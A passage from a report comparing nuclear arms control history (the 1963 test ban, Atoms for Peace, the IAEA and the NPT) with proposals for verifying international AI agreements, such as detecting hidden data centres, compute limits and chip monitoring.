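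A rough calculation shows how much difference it would have made to have seven inspections rather than three. Suppose the Soviet Union has 12 unidentified events in a year, one of them is a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. With three inspections they have a 25% chance of visiting the test site, and with seven they have a 58% chance. If two of the 12 events are tests, the chances of visiting at least one rise to 45% and 85%. Even three inspections would have made a series of secret tests very risky, provided that inspectors could recognise a test site when they reached it. Many in Washington still thought three were too few, and the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Kennedy's officials disagreed about the number. Even if the two sides had compromised, Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban on any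 terms Moscow could accept.

### The treaty without inspectors

The solution was to leave out underground tests, the only kind that could be mistaken for earthquakes. Atmospheric tests left radioactive debris that aircraft could collect outside Soviet territory, as one had in 1949, so nobody needed to visit the site. Eisenhower had proposed a ban on tests in the ocean and the lower atmosphere in April 1959, but Khrushchev had rejected it because the Americans would go on testing underground. He also rejected a similar treaty that Britain and the United States offered in August 1962. On 2 July 1963 he accepted the idea and, for the first time, did not also ask for a pause in underground tests.

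The final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July. The State Department record shows that Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections that day, and that Harriman and his British colleague, seeing no use in arguing, settled for the partial ban. The delegates finished the text ten days later. It has five short articles and does not mention verification. It also bans underground tests that spread debris beyond the testing country's borders, so that no country can cover a bomb with a little soil and call the test underground. A Pentagon panel had warned in 1962 that tests in outer space or inland waters would be hard to detect, but the US government accepted the risk.

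The treaty came into force in October 1963, and 113 more countries had signed by the end of the year. The three original parties stopped testing in the atmosphere for good, and fallout declined sharply. France and China refused to sign and carried out more than sixty atmospheric tests between them, the last in 1980.

The treaty hardly slowed the development of weapons. In the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The American military had made a vigorous underground testing programme one of its conditions for supporting the treaty. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that Kennedy had won that support "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament".

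The technical case for leaving out underground tests did not last either. Seismologists found that earthquakes produce surface waves more than six times as strong, on average, as those from explosions with equal P-waves. By the late 1960s this comparison let them identify events at the level the United States had wanted in 1963. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be hard to tell from explosions, but the number turned out to be about zero. Richards and Zavales calculate that the network proposed in 1958 would have done about ten times better than the Americans required. The experts had been too pessimistic, partly because they had few explosions to study, and most of the later data came from tests that a complete ban would have prevented.

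### National technical means

The three governments relied on their own instruments to check compliance with the test ban. Diplomats later called these "national technical means", and they became the basis of the first limits on missiles. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers, which satellites could count, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The satellites did much of what Open Skies had proposed. But the number of launchers was a poor measure of nuclear strength, because one missile can carry several warheads, and both countries added warheads while keeping within the limits.

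On-site inspection began only in 1987, with a treaty on medium-range missiles. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds that the strongest systems for verifying test bans, missile limits and nonproliferation have had no known major failures. Each replaced a weaker system, and some of the weaker ones had missed serious violations.

Baker's study was an early attempt to apply this record to AI. It concludes that the foreseeable problems of checking large training runs could become no worse than those governments have already managed with nuclear weapons. This would require an incomplete first system that governments could strengthen later, and methods of inspecting chips without exposing a company's secrets. Those methods did not exist in 2023.

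### Finding hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the task into tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first as the forbidden activity gets smaller. A small data centre looks like an ordinary building, much as a small underground test looks like an earthquake.

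A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. One program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital or supermarket. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container, with a type of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

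Sales records help, but they leave a large gap. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They also cannot rule out that a government could hide a data centre with as many as 100,000 H100s. Researchers have begun to look for the equivalent of Latter's cavity. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could train frontier models on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal it.

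Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computation, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The next table gives estimates of how long a hidden site would need to reach these limits, assuming that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Limit on a training run (operations) | Time needed with 1,000 H100s | Time needed with 10,000 H100s |
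|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ | About 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ | 79 years | 8 years |

Satellites could therefore help verify a limit of 10²⁷, but they would be almost useless for the limit of 10²⁴ in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because a site too small to recognise could exceed it within a month. The higher limit would probably have allowed every model trained by the end of 2025, and it would allow more capable models every year as training methods improve.

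### Checks inside the data centre

A stricter limit would need monitoring inside known data centres, where verification conflicts most with secrecy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods. The three technical ones are security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and espionage. These could start soon, though a government might choose staff who would keep quiet. Without much more research, a determined state could probably get round the technical methods.

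Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. One is a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts its operations. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Software can already recognise AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power and network use, but only when the operator cooperates, and nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the related problem of checking what operators declare against the electric current their chips draw.

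Some methods could make inspection less intrusive. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device on every cable that leaves a data centre. It would record hashes of all the data passing through. A hash is a short code that does not reveal the data but changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could later pick some of the hashes and ask for the matching data, which a secure facility would check without showing them to the inspector. Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Simpler measures are closer to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests joint monitoring of data centre entrances to stop anyone removing chips unnoticed. It says this should be feasible within two years and cites a 1991 missile treaty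 as precedent.

Research funding greatly advanced seismology. Before 1960 the American government spent about $0.7 million a year on it, and an official panel then won an increase to roughly $18 million. The results came too late for the negotiators of 1963. Governments that might want an AI treaty in a few years would have to pay for verification research now and let researchers practise in real data centres.

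Some Chinese and Western researchers are already working together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could turn broad goals into claims that each could check. The experts of 1958 did similar work, but they had instructions from their governments. In October 2026 Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November he and Xi agreed that people should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. Compliance would be very hard to check from outside, because satellite images cannot show whether an officer or a computer approved a strike.

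### What a narrow AI agreement could cover

An agreement without inspectors could limit the number and size of very large data centres, or stop new ones from being built. Satellites can watch a building site for months before anyone installs a chip. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out that a limit on how much compute a country owns is simpler to verify than a rule on its use. The country declares what it has, and others need only check that it has no large undeclared sites. Outsiders could estimate the declared sites' size from their power supply and cooling.

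A limit on megawatts would have the same weakness as SALT I. Each generation of chips does more computation with the same electricity, so a country could stay within the limit while its compute grew, much as the superpowers added warheads to a fixed number of launchers. Governments could correct for this by lowering the limit regularly or tracking chip sales. Neither measure would control better training methods, the use of existing models, or training spread across many small sites. Developers would put more effort into all of these, as weapons designers did with underground tests.

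The test ban also had an advantage that an AI agreement would lack. The radioactive debris that revealed a test was also the harm the public wanted to stop, so a treaty covering only the tests that could be detected this way removed nearly all of that harm. A large data centre is only a sign that someone may be training a dangerous model. Limiting data centres could slow training and give governments experience in checking each other, which Baker considers the usual route to stronger verification systems. But it could also reassure voters and politicians before the main danger had passed. After 1963 fallout no longer drove the campaign for a complete ban, and governments did not agree on the text of one until 1996. That treaty has still not come into force, although its network of some 300 monitoring stations is running.

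## Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The test ban of 1963 did not stop any country from building a reactor and making plutonium. By then the United States had spent almost ten years helping other countries build reactors. It had first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself under the 1946 Act, then offered it to countries that promised not to make weapons with it and, usually, let inspectors check.

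### Eisenhower's bank of fissile material

In his *Atoms for Peace* speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and fissile material to an international agency. The agency would store and guard the material and distribute it for use in medicine, farming and, above all, generating electricity in poor countries. The first contributions would be small. Eisenhower thought the plan's great virtue was that it could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" of worldwide inspection, the issue over which the talks of 1946 had failed.

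The speech grew out of a much gloomier document by Oppenheimer's disarmament panel, which had also discussed postponing the first hydrogen bomb test. The panel tried to estimate how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to ruin the American economy permanently. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), its estimates ranged from 600 to 15,000, and it thought the Soviets might have 600 within a few years. The panel urged the president to tell the public. Fischer, a former official who wrote the IAEA's history, recounts that Eisenhower's speechwriter produced drafts so bleak that the speech needed something hopeful, and that Eisenhower apparently thought of a shared pool in September.

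There were commercial and political motives too. American companies feared losing reactor sales to the British and Canadians. Senator John Pastore warned that if the Soviets were first to bring atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle".

The bank was also a disarmament plan. Fischer explains in *Looking back* that its chief purpose was to draw down both stockpiles until neither side had enough material for a knock-out blow. This would have favored the side with more material. For example, if the United States had 1,000 units of fissile material and the Soviet Union had 100, and they deposited 100 and 50 units respectively, the American lead would grow from 10:1 to 18:1 even though the Americans had given twice as much. Eisenhower made the same point in his diary two days after the speech. Unless both countries also stopped making new material, they could replace whatever they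 gave away.

### How the bank became the IAEA

Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, objected that the plan would spread weapon-grade material around the world. The risk was real, but Dulles doubted it, and his aide Gerard Smith had to explain to him that Molotov understood the technology better. Smith recalled that when the Soviets asked how the Americans would prevent the spread, the best reply the Americans could give was that "ways could be found". In May 1954 *Pravda* added, correctly, that the plan covered only a small quantity of material, and claimed that it would intensify the arms race, according to the CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal*.

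The United States said it would go ahead regardless, but it saw no point in giving up its own material while the Soviets kept theirs. In November 1954 it suggested that the agency act as a clearing house, matching countries that wanted nuclear supplies with countries that had them. Eight governments, most of them chosen because they produced uranium, began drafting a statute.

The Soviet Union joined the talks in July 1955. It wanted influence over the new agency and contact with foreign scientists, and did not want to leave nuclear cooperation to the Americans. It offered 50 kilograms of uranium-235, in fuel too weakly enriched for a bomb. The Americans partly revived their plan for a bank of nuclear material, and in October 1956 they promised 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and offered to match what other countries gave before July 1960. Eighty-one countries signed the statute, and the International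 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957.

The statute still has clauses about storing and guarding fissile material, but the bank never operated. By 1957 uranium was plentiful and cheap nuclear power was still far off, so the agency would have had few customers. Congress also preferred to supply countries directly, so that it could choose who received American material. The United States had agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959, and the Soviet Union had 26 by 1968. The Soviet Union made its customers return their used fuel instead of asking for inspections. This may have been the better safeguard, since used fuel contains the plutonium.

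American officials knew the risk they were taking. According to a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, the danger lay more in the spread of reactors and plutonium separation than in any material the United States gave away. By its estimate, an industrial country could build a suitable reactor for $10 to 15 million, and a plant to separate about 20 kilograms of plutonium a year for about $500,000. France had made separation easier by publishing its method at a conference in Geneva in August 1955. John Hall of the Atomic Energy Commission considered whether the United States should abandon the programme, and concluded that it should not because other suppliers would step in and impose fewer conditions.

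### What inspectors could and could not do

On paper, the inspectors had broad powers. They could go anywhere, see any data and question anyone who dealt with safeguarded material, at any time. The agency could examine the design of a plant, demand its records and require a country to deposit surplus plutonium with it. If the agency's board found that a country had broken its agreement, it had to tell the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action.

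These powers covered only what a country had received through the agency or had agreed to place under safeguards. An IAEA member could therefore build a reactor by itself and operate it without inspection. India wanted to keep the powers narrow. Its delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, objected to letting "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the members of the board, dominate the countries that needed help. Several developing countries compared the safeguards to colonialism.

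Thailand, apparently at American prompting, added a clause that let any state ask for inspection of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government asking to be inspected. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections in most of the world. The agency carried out its first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway, more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech.

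The consultants of 1946 had considered a system like this, in which states own the plants and outsiders inspect them, and had unanimously rejected it as the main protection. The IAEA had a smaller task than the Authority they proposed. It could not keep a country from being able to make a bomb, but it might notice in time that the country had started making one.

### Counting the fuel at one reactor

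Inspectors work out how much nuclear material a plant should contain and compare this with what they find. At a power reactor they mostly count fuel assemblies. Each assembly is a bundle of metal rods holding roughly 460 kilograms of uranium in total. The numbers below are invented but realistic for a year at a large reactor.

| Entry in the account | Fuel assemblies |
|---|---|
| Present at the last yearly count (20 new, 157 in the reactor, 300 used) | 477 |
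| New assemblies delivered since then | +52 |
| Used assemblies sent away | −40 |
| Should be present | 489 |
| Found by the inspectors | 488 |

About 1% of a used fuel assembly is plutonium, or nearly 5 kilograms. The IAEA assumes that a country could make a first bomb from 8 kilograms, so two missing assemblies would be enough. Inspectors check serial numbers, seal the reactor and leave cameras running so that nobody can swap a used assembly for a dummy between visits.

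The method is much weaker at a plant that separates plutonium, because workers there dissolve the fuel and have to measure a liquid. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, a loss of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could go unnoticed.

### India's test of 1974

Canada agreed in 1956 to give India a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States sold India the heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor and heavy water only for peaceful purposes, but neither supplier obtained the right to send inspectors. India had also opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which Fischer notes it planned to use as fuel in CIRUS.

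A reactor of this kind makes a little under one gram of plutonium per megawatt per day. At its full power of 40 megawatts, CIRUS could make about 10 kilograms in 300 days. In the mid-1960s India opened a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, to separate the plutonium. On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device containing about 6 kilograms of plutonium under the Rajasthan desert.

India called this a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise. The claim was more plausible then than it sounds now, because both superpowers had studied using nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. But Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would treat any explosion as a breach, and it now ended nuclear cooperation with India.

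Inspectors could not have prevented India's test. They would have seen fuel go from CIRUS to the Trombay reprocessing plant, which safeguards allow, and might later have found plutonium missing from the store. But India would then have had to break an agreement openly, instead of only having to argue about what "peaceful" meant.

### Whether civilian help spreads weapons

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested the link statistically in a 2009 article and in the book *Atomic Assistance* (2012). He collected more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. After allowing for factors such as wealth and military rivalry, he found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or build a bomb, especially if they also faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that this is because civilian help trains people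 and makes a bomb look cheaper and more achievable.

Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, doubts that ordinary civilian cooperation, the kind of help Fuhrmann counted, does much to spread nuclear weapons. In Kroenig's own data, countries were more likely to get the bomb if they had received bomb designs, fissile material, or plants for uranium enrichment or plutonium separation. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He argued that such programmes attract attention, and that a country that depends on imported fuel has more to lose from sanctions.

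Governments that already want a bomb may also seek civilian nuclear help, which could produce a correlation between such help and weapons programs even if the help has no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, 10 want a bomb. Nine of those 10 ask for and receive a reactor, and so do 45 of the other 90. Of the 54 countries with reactors, 9 (17%) want a bomb, compared with 1 of the 46 without (2%), although the reactors did not change what any country wanted. Researchers can try to correct for this, but they cannot measure what a government secretly wants.

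They also rest on few cases, since only eight countries besides the superpowers have built a bomb, while dozens have accepted civilian help. Kroenig's distinction seems the most useful result for policy. India needed a reactor well suited to making plutonium and a plant to separate it, and a supplier can refuse to export either while still selling inspected power stations.

### The treaty of 1968

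The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but must not help others to get them. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their civilian programmes. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate "in good faith" towards disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

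Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' explanation of why the NPT succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed. By the 1960s each superpower could devastate the other, and neither gained from more countries having nuclear weapons. They were also asking other countries to make the sacrifice. The Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs and the Soviet Union its secrecy, whereas the NPT set no date by which either had to give up any weapons.

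The Soviet Union cared most about West Germany, which had promised in 1954 not to make atomic weapons on its own territory but could still have shared another country's. The United States had proposed a "multilateral force" of 25 ships, carrying 200 nuclear missiles and crewed by sailors from several NATO countries. It hoped that a share in this fleet would stop the Germans from wanting their own bomb. The United States would have kept a veto over firing the missiles, but the Soviet Union would not sign a treaty that allowed the fleet.

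President Johnson stopped pressing for the proposed NATO nuclear force at the end of 1964. Two years later the superpowers agreed on treaty wording that banned the transfer of nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. American bombs could stay in West Germany as long as Americans controlled them. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, called the treaty "the Morgenthau Plan squared", after a wartime proposal to strip Germany of its industry. A new West German government signed the treaty in 1969, and the country ratified it in 1975.

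India never signed the treaty, and has always complained that it permanently privileges the states that tested early. The nuclear powers' record supports the complaint. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, writes in the magazine Asterisk that the superpowers still had some 57,000 weapons when the Cold War ended. The other members had one strong means of pressure, because the treaty was to last only 25 years unless they extended it, but in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Many of them had good reason to accept an unequal treaty because it also bound their neighbours.

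### Why there are nine nuclear states

In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do: the five that the treaty recognises, plus Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The study behind Kennedy's warning was much more accurate. In it, McNamara named eight countries that might build a bomb by 1973, and four of them eventually did: China, Israel, India and South Africa, which later dismantled its six weapons. The other four were Sweden, Australia, Japan and West Germany. McNamara's main mistake was expecting many more countries to follow as the cost fell.

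Robichaud thinks most governments could have built a bomb but decided it was not worth it. He gives four reasons: protection by a superpower, controls on nuclear exports, the threat of sanctions or attack, and a growing belief that respectable countries do not have such weapons. He thinks the last may have mattered most. McNamara's list suggests that protection was at least as important, because three of the four countries that held back were American allies. The fourth, Sweden, was not an ally and gave up its programme in the 1960s as cost and political opposition grew.

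It is hard to say how much the treaty itself contributed, since many governments signed because they had already decided against a bomb. Robichaud compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. It became more of a barrier after India's test, when the main suppliers agreed on which exports should require safeguards. The treaty probably did more to make governments' decisions last than to change their minds, because a later government that wanted a bomb would have to break an agreement and expel inspectors.

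The inspectors failed seriously in Iraq, which belonged to the treaty and accepted inspections at its declared sites while running a secret weapons programme. The IAEA uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The protocol is voluntary, and about 140 countries have accepted it.

### The review conference and Iran in 2026

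The treaty has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). They meet roughly every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) explains that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear plants. The five recognised nuclear powers, which agreed on little else, worked together to remove specific commitments on disarmament. The president of the conference then asked for a purely procedural agreement, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026).

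Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and Iran has not let inspectors back into them. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that in the last quarter the IAEA inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. The IAEA had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

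According to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60% in June 2025. By the IAEA's measure, that would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Nobody outside Iran can say where it is. Inspectors account for nuclear material by updating their last count, so they cannot simply resume after a gap of a year and a half. They would have to find the uranium, measure it again and decide whether to believe Iran's explanation for any shortage.

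Iran told the IAEA in February that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable", according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Later that month another war began, and Iran's nuclear sites came under attack again. Iran was not blameless, since the IAEA had found it in breach of its obligations before the first attack. Still, other governments may conclude that declaring a plant to inspectors also helps an enemy target it.

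### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 the leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?*, defend the comparison. They value the IAEA for combining technical skill with political authority and enough independence to contradict its most powerful member, as it did over Iraq in 2003. They answer the objection that AI is only software by arguing that it runs on physical machines that need space and power.

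A deeper difference, Robichaud argues in Asterisk, is that the IAEA knows which activities could lead to a bomb, while people do not agree on which AI activities are dangerous. The IAEA's job is to keep civilian material out of military hands, but an AI system built for an ordinary commercial purpose might be as dangerous as a military one. An inspector could therefore confirm that a company was doing exactly what it had declared and still miss the danger.

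Material accounting would carry over only partly to AI. An agency could count chips much as it counts fuel assemblies, because a stolen chip would be missing from the inventory. The same method would not detect the theft of model weights, because someone can copy them and leave the original in place.

The IAEA also took a long time to become useful. Backovsky and Bryson accept that twelve years is too long to wait for an AI agency, and the IAEA did not start inspecting whole civilian programmes until the 1970s. An AI agency might become useful sooner if a few governments set it up among themselves, as eight governments did with the first draft of the IAEA's statute, and invited others later.

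The United Nations has not created an equivalent of the IAEA for AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to report on AI's risks and benefits outside the military field, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is due to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither has the power to inspect. In September 2025 the American representative, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, partly to share the technology with developing countries.

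### What a sharing bargain could offer

Hatz notes that O'Keefe modelled his "Chips for Peace" plan on Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Under the plan, a club of states would share AI's benefits and restrict chips. Whether this spread the danger would depend largely on what the members shared.

| What a country receives | What it could do after breaking its promise | Rough nuclear counterpart |
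|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Little, once the supplier cuts it off | Isotopes for hospitals |
| Chips in a data centre on its own territory | Train or run forbidden models until the chips wear out | A research reactor |
| Model weights | Run, alter and copy the model indefinitely | Separated plutonium |

Access over the internet is the safest of these options. It resembles the Soviet practice of taking back used fuel, because the supplier keeps the part that matters most. But many governments would ask for chips at home, as India and others wanted their own reactors, because the supplier's power to cut off criminals would also let it cut off a country in a trade dispute.

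The offer would also have to be generous to persuade a country to give up its own AI programme. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called for a $3 billion fund to help developing countries with AI. At 2025 prices this would buy about 96,000 H100s, or less than half a per cent of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide, and a share of that would hardly be enough. But most countries have no prospect of building frontier AI, so they would be giving up very little and might accept a modest offer. The few that could build it would want military protection or a say in how others use it, as West Germany did with nuclear weapons.

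The United States is already sharing AI through separate deals, much as Congress bypassed the IAEA in the 1950s. In July 2025 Trump signed an order promoting exports of complete American AI systems. That November his government approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with conditions on security and reporting. Such conditions protect the chips from theft or resale. The United States could also require buyers to limit what they train and to admit inspectors, and it would be easier to demand this before the chips arrive than afterwards.

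A supplier can impose conditions only if its customers cannot get the same thing elsewhere without those conditions. Canada refused to sell uranium to France unless France accepted safeguards. In 1963 France bought it from South Africa instead, without safeguards and, according to Fischer, at a third of the price Canada had quoted. Chinese companies now give away the weights of models that are only some months behind the best American ones. As long as they do, a country that dislikes American terms can use a Chinese model and be only those months behind. That would change if Washington and Beijing agreed on common terms, as Washington and Moscow did in 1968.

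## What the nine cases share and what carries over to AI

The nine measures compare as follows. The rival is the state whose nuclear programme each measure concerned, usually the Soviet Union.

| Measure | Did governments adopt it? | Did a rival have to agree? | How anyone could check compliance | How long it lasted | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying up the world's uranium | Yes, in 1944 | No | Contracts with the sellers | About five years as a bid for monopoly | Ore for American bombs, and probably some months' delay to the Soviet one |
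| International ownership (Acheson–Lilienthal) | No | Yes | International staff would run the plants, and any other mine would be a violation | Never began | The basis of the American offer at the United Nations |
| The Baruch Plan | No | Yes | Inspectors free to enter any country | Three years of talks | No agreement |
| The Atomic Energy Act | Yes, in 1946 | No | Licences, inspections and FBI checks at home | Eight years for the ban on private reactors; the secrecy rules remain | Civilian control of the programme, and a break with Britain |
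| Preventive war | No | No | Not applicable | Debated on and off until 1964 | Nothing |
| Dispersal and shelters | In small part, from 1951 | No | Tax certificates and surveys of shelter space | Little more than a decade as a serious effort | Little dispersal, and shelter space on paper for 100 million people |
| Renouncing the hydrogen bomb | No | Only for the joint pledge | Distant detection of tests | Never began | Nothing |
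| General disarmament and the test ban | Only the test ban, in 1963 | Yes | National technical means | Still in force | Much less fallout, but hardly any slowing of weapons development |
| Atoms for Peace, the IAEA and the NPT | Yes, in 1957 and 1968 | Not for the IAEA, but yes for the NPT | Inspectors in countries without the bomb | Still in force | Probably fewer nuclear states |

### When governments adopted radical measures

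Governments acted faster when no rival had to agree. Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust before the bomb existed, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act less than a year after Hiroshima. The superpowers did not limit their nuclear testing by treaty until 1963.

But freedom to act alone was not enough. The United States could have attacked the Soviet Union, moved its own cities or renounced the hydrogen bomb without Soviet consent, and apart from a little dispersal it did none of these things. The Trust and the Act also had the advantage that hardly anyone at home lost by them. Few people had wanted uranium before the war, and the private atomic industry that Congress outlawed barely existed. Dispersal, by contrast, threatened the industrial states with the loss of new factories, and shelters would have cost taxpayers a great deal. The hydrogen bomb is the exception.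 Voters would have lost nothing if Truman had renounced it, but his advisers feared what the Soviet Union might do if it alone had the bomb.

Rivals reached agreements when each side could check the other with little intrusion and neither had to accept lasting inferiority. The test ban fits this pattern closely. Aircraft and instruments outside Soviet territory could detect a violation, both superpowers already had hydrogen bombs, and both could go on testing underground. The Baruch Plan, which failed, met neither condition. It required open borders and would have left the Soviet Union without a bomb while the United States kept its own until the last stage.

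The NPT fits less well, because the members without nuclear weapons accepted both inspection and a permanently lower rank. The testing moratorium is a clearer exception, because it held for almost three years even though nobody could reliably detect small underground explosions. The two conditions also made an agreement possible without guaranteeing one. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed in 1949 met both, but Truman never offered it to Stalin.

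Governments took sweeping plans seriously for only a short time. Zaidi and Dafoe find that by the middle of 1946, around the time Baruch made his speech, the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. Some later plans were just as ambitious. In 1949 more than a hundred congressmen sponsored the resolution for a world federation, and in 1961 McCloy and Zorin agreed on principles for abolishing nearly all weapons. But these plans were easy to support, because signing a resolution or a list of principles didn't require anyone to give anything up.

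Later shocks brought back the willingness to act, though only for narrower measures. The Cuban missile crisis helped produce the test ban, India's nuclear explosion led suppliers to agree on export rules, and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme led to the Additional Protocol. It also helped the negotiators in 1963 that Britain and the United States had offered a similar treaty the year before. By contrast, Bush had only a week to draft American policy in November 1945, when the opportunity was much greater.

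### How much one history can show

The evidence for these patterns is weaker than nine independent cases would provide. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear years as a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise learning more from how officials formed beliefs and chose strategies than from how things turned out.

The same caution applies to the nine cases, which involve one rivalry and many of the same people. Groves was involved in the Trust, the Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946, the secrecy rules and the argument for destroying rivals' atomic plants. Oppenheimer was involved in the same plan and in both attempts to hold back the hydrogen bomb. Patterns across these cases may partly reflect how a few Americans thought.

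Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that historians have written far less about the Soviet side. This matters most for the claim about inferiority, which depends on what Soviet leaders wanted. Stalin's telegrams have already made the Soviet concessions of 1946 look less promising, and further documents could change that assessment again.

Studying a different technology would be a better test than adding a tenth nuclear case. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that the next best comparison is the attempts to put aviation under international control between 1920 and 1945.

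### Three uses of the nuclear comparison

In the 43 works that Hatz reviewed, researchers use the comparison in three ways, none of which requires AI to resemble a bomb closely.

AI researchers borrow concepts from nuclear history, look to it for warnings, and use the radical plans of the 1940s to widen the range of policies that people are willing to discuss. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for example, revive international ownership for this last purpose. A precedent of this kind can show that serious people once considered an idea, but not that the idea would work. The two plans that AI researchers most often revive, Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch, both failed.

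The borrowed concepts can be more productive. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues that combines a nuclear arms race with a patent race, in which whoever finishes first gains most. In this model, work on safety can increase the danger. Suppose a developer would otherwise release a system with a 10% chance of disaster. New safety methods halve the risk at every stage of development, so the developer feels able to release a less mature system, whose risk would have been 30% and is now 15%. The chance of disaster is then higher than it would have been without the new methods.

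Stafford and colleagues also find that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. This complicates the lesson of the test ban, because the equality that makes an agreement acceptable to both sides can also lead them to take more risks until they reach one.

Hatz cites Toby Ord's 2022 study of the Manhattan Project as one of the warnings. Ord argues that even with security as strict as at Los Alamos, the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak, and rivals would stay close behind. A developer who postponed safety research until just before building such a system would therefore have very little time to do it. Katja Grace's 2015 study of Szilard's campaign for secrecy among physicists found that the campaign had limited or ambiguous success.

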